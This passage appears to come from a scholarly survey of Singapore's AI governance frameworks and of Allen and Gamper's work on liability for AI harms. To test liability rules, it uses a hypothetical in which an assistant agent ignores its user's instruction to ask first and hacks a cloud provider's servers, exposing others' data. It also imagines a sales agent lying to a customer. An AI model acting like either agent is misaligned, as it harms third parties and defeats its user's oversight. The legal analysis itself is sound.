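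There is already some evidence of Singapore's influence. In early 2024 the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance that largely follows the Model Framework, with similar principles and the same freedom for companies to adapt them. Allen and Martin Liao have also written an article on whether there is a "Singapore effect" in digital trade and investment. The phrase echoes the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad.

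But the article is cautious about other countries copying Singapore's approach. Singapore is small and wealthy, the same party has governed it for decades, and officials and companies are used to working out rules together. Its population is ageing, so automation seems more necessary there than in countries with many young workers. People there also seem fairly relaxed about AI, although the evidence is thin. In a 2023 survey cited in the article, about two-thirds of respondents had used generative AI and most of those users liked it, but only 210 people took part.

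The most important condition is probably that Singapore's government can legislate quickly when it wants to. Allen and colleagues point to cryptocurrency, where the authorities were willing to step in firmly to protect the public. A company may follow a voluntary code mainly because it expects a binding one to follow if it doesn't. A country with a slow or divided legislature could therefore adopt the whole Model Framework and get much less out of it.

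### Whether voluntary rules are enough

Allen and colleagues raise the main criticism themselves, writing that the lack of strict regulation "raises questions about long-term accountability", particularly now that generative AI has brought new risks of misinformation and loss of privacy. They suggest that Singapore could add stronger accountability measures, but they do not draft any. When they wrote, no rule required a company to test its chatbot with AI Verify.

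They reply that Singapore does not depend on goodwill alone, because the general law is enforceable. This seems right for harms that people notice, such as a car crash or a wrong payment. It is less convincing when a program filters out someone's job application, because the applicant may never learn that there was anything to sue over. Regulators with a duty to inspect are most useful in such cases, and voluntary frameworks don't create that duty.

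The article also draws on an earlier comparison by Luna and other co-authors, who checked the official documents of six jurisdictions against 15 processes for governing generative AI. The EU and the United States had broader coverage. Singapore did well on testing models and ethical design, and was the only one of the six to deal fully with toxic output. It covered five processes only in part and had significant gaps in five more, including users' control over their own data. These counts are rough because the article puts one process, control over distribution and access, in both groups. They also measure only what governments have written down, not how companies behave.

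Another problem is that IMDA wrote a separate document for generative AI, even though it meant the Model Framework to apply to any technology and to change as technology changed. Allen and colleagues say this "somewhat undermines the generality" of the original framework. IMDA has since written another separate document.

### What Singapore has added since

The new framework covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user and can, for example, change a database or make a payment. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it in Davos in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a release from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), sets out the framework's four parts.

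A retailer that wants an AI agent to handle refunds should first limit the risk, for instance by letting the agent see orders but not staff records, and by capping each refund at $200. A named employee should approve anything larger. The retailer should test the agent before use and restrict it to an approved list of outside services. It should also tell customers that they are dealing with an agent and train its staff to work with one.

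The second step is the weakest. The ministry itself warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. An employee who has approved 500 sensible refunds will probably not check the next one carefully, and this problem grows as the agent improves.

Compliance is again voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) places Singapore close to an approach in which the organisation that deploys an AI system carries the main responsibility, rather than the laboratory that built it. This makes sense for permissions and approvals, which the deployer controls, but less sense for a flaw deep in the AI model, which the deployer can neither see nor fix.

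The government came under more pressure to act in autumn 2026. In September, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, Teo wrote that people need to trust AI before they can use it with confidence. AsiaOne took this as a hint of legislation in *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). By early October the government was considering tougher requirements for risky uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). For the time being, it maintained that existing guidelines already covered agents, as Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*.

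A week later IMDA announced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for firms that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Accreditation helps companies find competent testers but does not by itself oblige them to hire one. On 4 November the senior minister of state Jasmin Lau told Parliament that work on safeguards and standards for agents was continuing with industry and foreign partners, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

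Allen and colleagues had predicted much of this. They expected new standards and no radical change, unless a scandal or shock led to quick legislation for a particular sector. Their forecast has been right so far, though binding rules for high-risk uses look more likely now than they did in January 2025.

### Copyright, language models and city data

Allen also wrote *When Code Creates*, a survey of the issues that AI raises for intellectual property law, with Trina Ha, Joo Lin Teh, Byron Kurappiah and Huijuan Peng, whose doctorate he supervises. CAIDG and the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore published it in February 2024.

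"Governing intelligence" discusses the very broad exception in Singapore's copyright law for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. Allen and colleagues suspect that legislators had in mind systems that sort and classify data, and might have written the exception differently had they foreseen programs that produce new text and pictures. The exception benefits AI developers, but it may also allow authors' work to be used to train systems that compete with them.

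AI Singapore, a national research programme, is funding a larger project on trustworthy and responsible language models for "Singapore-specific governance issues", with S$500,000 over 36 months from March 2024. Allen leads the project jointly with Soujanya Poria, Roy Lee and Ilya Farber. Singapore Management University administers the grant with the Singapore University of Technology and Design and an institute of A*STAR, the state research agency.

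The case for local models is partly linguistic. "Governing intelligence" describes SEA-LION, a family of models that AI Singapore, IMDA and A*STAR built for Southeast Asian languages, which are scarce in the data most developers use. IMDA also argues that most large models come from Western countries with different norms. For a public agency, a model that confuses local rules with American ones could be a more immediate problem than one with the wrong values.

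"Beyond Consent", which Allen wrote with Wenxi Zhang and Sharanya Shanmugam for *International Data Privacy Law*, is about Singapore's "hybrid approach" to governing data in smart cities. Consent works reasonably well as a basis for using personal data when somebody signs up for an app, but a city cannot ask every pedestrian who passes a sensor at a road crossing for permission. It therefore needs another justification for using such data, and other limits on its use. Allen had approached the subject from constitutional law in July 2023, in a conference paper in Wellington that linked smart-city data to the "third source" of government power, the everyday things that officials do without a statute.

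### Responsible AI in public administration

Governments also use AI to make decisions about people. IMDA wrote the Model Framework for private organisations, while Singapore's public agencies follow an internal technology manual, IM8. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a 2024 revision of IM8 introduced controls that vary with the level of risk, but the government has not published the whole manual. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether an agency has followed its own rules. Under the theory in Allen's book about the executive, the common law would still limit what an official may do with an AI system, whatever rules the manual contains.

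Allen's main project on this subject is "Operationalising Responsible AI in Public Administration", with David Lo, a professor of computer science at SMU who works on software engineering. The Ministry of Education gave it S$250,000 over two years from December 2023, and the same grant supported "Governing intelligence". Allen and Lo also took on guest-editing a themed issue of the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, with a call for papers titled "Responsible AI in Public Administration".

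He had set out the basic idea in September 2023 in a talk at TechLaw.Fest, a legal technology conference in Singapore. The SMU Centre for AI and Data Governance's *Operationalising 'Responsible AI' in Public Administration* (2023) summarises the talk. Allen divided responsible AI into a technical layer, which includes clean data and model design; an organisational layer, which covers how an agency deploys the system and what its staff do; and an external layer of legal liability.

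Suppose a housing agency uses a model to rank requests for urgent repairs. The model has learned from past complaints, so it underrates blocks where tenants rarely complain because they don't speak English well. The developer could fix this technical fault with better data. The officer who approves the rankings gets 200 a day and hardly reads them. Better data won't help with this, and only the agency can give the officer more time. If a ceiling then falls in on a tenant whose request was ranked near the bottom, the tenant needs a decision to challenge or somebody to sue.

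In the talk, Allen saw a possible shift towards an "ethics of the service" model, in which AI developers share responsibility for ethical use with people outside the development team. The term suggests judging the whole service a citizen receives, which in the housing example seems clearly better than judging the model alone. He also wanted developers and agencies to keep revising systems as they learn from experience, and to build tools that help officials decide instead of replacing them. The housing example shows a risk here, because a tool can replace an officer's judgement even when the officer stays in the job.

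When responsibility is shared, the developer can blame the agency, the agency can blame the officer, and the officer can blame the software. Good engineering and management make failures rarer, but they do not determine who pays when one happens. The liability layer does, and Allen later developed a framework for it with Florian Gamper.

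## Who is liable for what AI does, 2022–2026

An AI system can do serious damage that nobody intended or foresaw. The victim can't sue the system because it lacks legal personality, which is the capacity of people and companies to hold legal rights and duties. It owns nothing, so either somebody else pays or the victim bears the loss. Allen has published on this problem since 2022, first alone and then with Florian Gamper, who works at SMU's law school and Maastricht University.

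### Harm without an obvious culprit

In spring 2026 IMDA brought together more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community to discuss AI agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical case they worked through. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from company Y and has told it to ask her before it does anything high-impact. One evening she tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her details, but Z, the cloud provider that hosts the document, is down for maintenance. Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so the agent hacks into Z's servers. Z loses money, and the agent accidentally makes other people's documents public, exposing some of those people to identity theft.

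Under fault-based liability, which requires proof of carelessness or intent, the victims would probably sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took too little care, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Each of these would be hard to prove here. Y may have no close relationship with the victims, and a duty to them could amount to a duty to the whole world. Y may also have tested the agent properly, and Alice's instruction was sensible. A judge might find that hacking a cloud provider is too remote from booking a class. Someone in the group suggested that because everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, it was foreseeable that something unforeseen would happen. But a court would still need to identify a type of harm that the defendant should have foreseen.

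Strict liability, which applies whether or not anyone was at fault, would spare victims most of this argument. For example, the law could make one company pay them first and let it recover shares from the others. The group disagreed about whether strict liability suits AI agents. Supporters pointed out how hard it is to trace fault through a model's training, the product built on it and the user's instructions. Others worried that companies would stay out of the market if their liability had no clear limit.

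Most members thought that contract and negligence law, perhaps with some adaptation, could deal with many cases. The hardest case is when the agent does harm even though everyone took reasonable care.

### How code can act in law

Allen's work on liability grew out of a more abstract question about how a program can do anything in law. He gave a talk on it in Berlin in October 2019, and the Weizenbaum Institute's announcement, *Abracadabra! Law, Language, and Agency in Virtual Worlds* (2019), describes his subject as the "agentive nature" of smart contracts. He was interested in decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that use such programs to organise their members' joint undertakings. He described them as bodies that could act collectively without human organs such as a company's board.

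He developed the idea in a draft for a November 2021 seminar. His abstract, which the research project COHUBICOL (2021) published, compares code with magic as anthropologists understand it, where a person changes the world by saying the right words. Legal documents also work a little like this. A tenant's valid notice ending a lease itself changes what tenant and landlord owe each other. Lawyers call this an act-in-the-law. Allen argues that they need a better account of "documentary acts", by analogy with speech acts such as promising, and of "automated acts-in-the-law", which software carries out. In February 2025 Singapore Management University listed an article on the subject, "Abracadabra", as forthcoming.

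The comparison helps explain what agency could mean for a machine. Suppose an airline's program cancels a passenger's booking without any employee making a decision about that passenger. The program has acted in the limited sense that it has changed the passenger's legal position. But the cancellation has legal effect only because the law treats it as the airline's, much as Sally's typing, in Allen's book on the executive, needed a rule to make it count as an act of the Crown. A program can therefore perform a legally effective act without having any rights or duties of its own.

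### From the 2022 chapter to the 2026 paper

Allen's chapter "Agency and Liability" came out in 2022 in *Artificial Intelligence*, an Edward Elgar handbook edited by the lawyer Charles Kerrigan. Allen and Gamper updated the chapter for the second edition, and the Penn Libraries catalogue lists the new version as "Liability and agency". It grew from 17 pages to about 25, judging by the bookseller Wildy's contents list.

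They then posted a paper with almost the same title, "Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency", on the research repository SSRN. The American legal theorist Lawrence Solum recommended it in October 2026 and reproduced the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). According to the abstract, liability must ultimately fall on human beings or legal persons such as companies. The paper also covers accountability in public law.

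Allen and Gamper use the concepts of artifactuality, affordance, agentivity and attribution to analyse what machines do. The abstract does not define these terms, but they have fairly settled meanings elsewhere.

Artifactuality is the quality of being an artefact, something people made. Someone built an AI system and someone chose to use it, however surprising its behaviour is. An affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is something an object makes it possible to do, as a handle makes it possible to pull a door. The idea suits AI agents well, because their tools largely determine how much harm they can do. An agent that can only read Alice's calendar can't hack anybody, even if it runs on the same model as an agent that can.

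In linguistics, agentivity is the degree to which something is presented as the doer of an action. Calling an AI agent that plans its own steps more agentive than a spreadsheet therefore doesn't imply that either is a person. In law, attribution means deciding whose act something was. If Allen and Gamper use the words in roughly these ways, artifactuality, affordance and agentivity describe the system and its behaviour, while attribution connects that behaviour to someone who can be held responsible for it.

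### Neither a person nor a mere tool

An article on LawTech.Asia, a law and technology website, distinguishes between treating AI systems as mere tools, as agents and as legal persons. Allen and Gamper reject legal personality for AI and call the "mere tools" view simplistic. They want to analyse machine behaviour "without untethering responsibility from human control".

Alice's case shows what is wrong with both. If the agent is a mere tool, its acts are hers, so Alice hacked Z even though she was asleep and had told the agent to ask first. This result would suit Company Y, whose terms of use already hold users responsible for whatever the agent does. But Y and the developer of the underlying model had much more influence than Alice over whether the agent would follow her instruction.

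A supporter of the tool view could reply that the law also holds manufacturers responsible for defective tools. That covers some cases, but it is hard to say what was defective here. The browser software, for instance, correctly carried out every click the agent chose.

If the agent is a legal person instead, Z can sue it, but it has no money. Y might also argue that the agent, not Y, was the wrongdoer. Lee, Ryan and colleagues raise this worry in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (2026), asking whether a developer, deployer or user can escape responsibility by pointing to the system's autonomy.

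The remaining approach borrows from the law of agency, in which one person, such as an estate agent, acts for another. Agency law fits AI awkwardly because a legal agent normally owes duties to the person they represent, and software cannot owe duties.

### Choosing between fault, strict liability and a ban

Allen and Gamper use a matrix in which an AI system's transparency, supervision and predictability determine the appropriate legal response. The responses range from conventional fault-based liability to strict liability and regulatory prohibition.

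The reasoning seems to be that negligence law works well when a court can find out what happened, somebody could have intervened, and the harm was foreseeable. As a system becomes more opaque, less supervised or less predictable, victims find it harder to prove that anyone was careless, and the case for strict liability gets stronger. A ban makes sense when compensating people afterwards isn't good enough.

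In an example that is not Allen and Gamper's own, a supermarket delivers groceries with a pavement robot that follows fixed routes and keeps a clear log. An employee watches its camera and can press a stop button. One day the robot hits a pedestrian at a crossing while the employee is reading messages. The log shows that the employee had six seconds to stop it. The pedestrian can prove carelessness, so fault-based liability is enough.

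With the same log and supervision, the robot becomes less predictable if new software lets it choose its own routes. It might make 9,000 uneventful trips, then suddenly turn through an outdoor café and break a customer's ankle, even though the employee was watching and pressed the button at once. Nobody was obviously careless, so the customer would probably get nothing under a fault-based rule, but under strict liability the supermarket would pay. If the supermarket then withdrew the supervision as well, a regulator might reasonably ban the robots from pavements.

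Negligence law could still cover the second accident if it was careless to send out such an unpredictable robot at all. But this amounts to strict liability if the accident alone is enough to prove carelessness.

However, the three factors alone can't justify a ban, because a chess program can be opaque, unpredictable and entirely unsupervised without needing to be banned. The severity of the possible harm must also matter, as it does in Singapore's Model Framework.

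Transparency is also hard to judge. Alice's agent left a readable record of its reasoning, in which it considered asking her but decided it could not reach her in time. IMDA cautions that such records do not always reflect how a model arrived at an action, so a system could appear transparent in court while giving the judge the wrong explanation.

Strict liability also conflicts somewhat with the aim of tying responsibility to human control. The supermarket did not control the robot's turn into the café, but it controlled whether the robot was on the pavement and made money from having it there. The position seems consistent if "control" includes the decision to use a system. In Singapore, a general rule of this kind would probably need an Act of Parliament, since the country has no product liability law to extend.

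The book *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* sorts the cases differently. It proposes vicarious liability for autonomous software agents, similar to an employer's liability for employees. It also proposes enterprise liability where human and machine contributions are inseparable, and a collective fund where many AI systems interact. The fund addresses a problem that a matrix for rating single systems could easily miss. If 40 companies' trading agents react to one another and cause a loss, each agent might look predictable and well supervised on its own.

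### Whether an AI system could be a legal person

Allen can hardly argue that legal personality for AI is impossible. He argued in his doctorate that legal institutions are institutional facts, and if they are, a legislature could make a program a legal person much as it does with companies. The article on LawTech.Asia argues for something like this for "strong AI", systems that really understand things. It extends two theories of the company, on which corporate personality is a legal fiction or a grant from the state. *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann 2021) also disputes the view that AI systems cannot or should not bear legal responsibility. The real question is therefore whether giving them personality would be a good idea.

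In *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List starts from the same comparison with companies. He points out that organised groups and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world. The law already holds companies responsible. List tentatively concludes that some AI systems might, under certain conditions, also qualify as responsible moral agents with limited rights and legal personhood.

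Alice's agent was pursuing goals when it broke into Z's servers, but a moral agent would also have to be able to judge that the break-in was wrong and hold back for that reason. List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents, if some arrangement transfers liability for what they do, or both.

This challenge is especially serious for Allen because he treats the office of the Crown as an actor. But an office has a human occupant, and a company has directors and assets. An AI system has none of these unless somebody supplies them. If the law made Y put S$10 million into a fund for its agents' victims, Z could claim on the fund whether or not the agent was a person. Without the fund, personhood would let Z sue an agent that could not pay.

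When somebody has agreed to take on the liability, List's position and Allen and Gamper's lead to much the same result, because a person or a company pays. They differ when nobody has taken on liability for a moral AI system, which List's condition would still allow into high-stakes use. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. Da Silva adds that arrangements to transfer liability plausibly work only by applying independently justified rules about group responsibility, so AI doesn't need special ones. Allen and Gamper seem to have the stronger argument on compensation, at least, while List's case is stronger on moral blame, which a theory of who pays doesn't have to settle.

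Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also reject personhood and divide responsibility among the humans involved. Like Allen and Gamper, they rely on a set of factors, but they use theirs to assess "artificial intentionality", because parts of criminal law, copyright and free speech law depend on intention. By contrast, Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, and that people who use them might therefore escape liability. They propose applying objective standards, which judge conduct by whether it was reasonable, whatever anyone's state of mind.

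Allen and Gamper's three factors are better suited to accidents than to wrongs of this kind. If an AI sales agent lies to a customer to close a deal, and nobody at the company knew it would, strict liability could get the customer's money back, but it would not settle whether the company had committed fraud.
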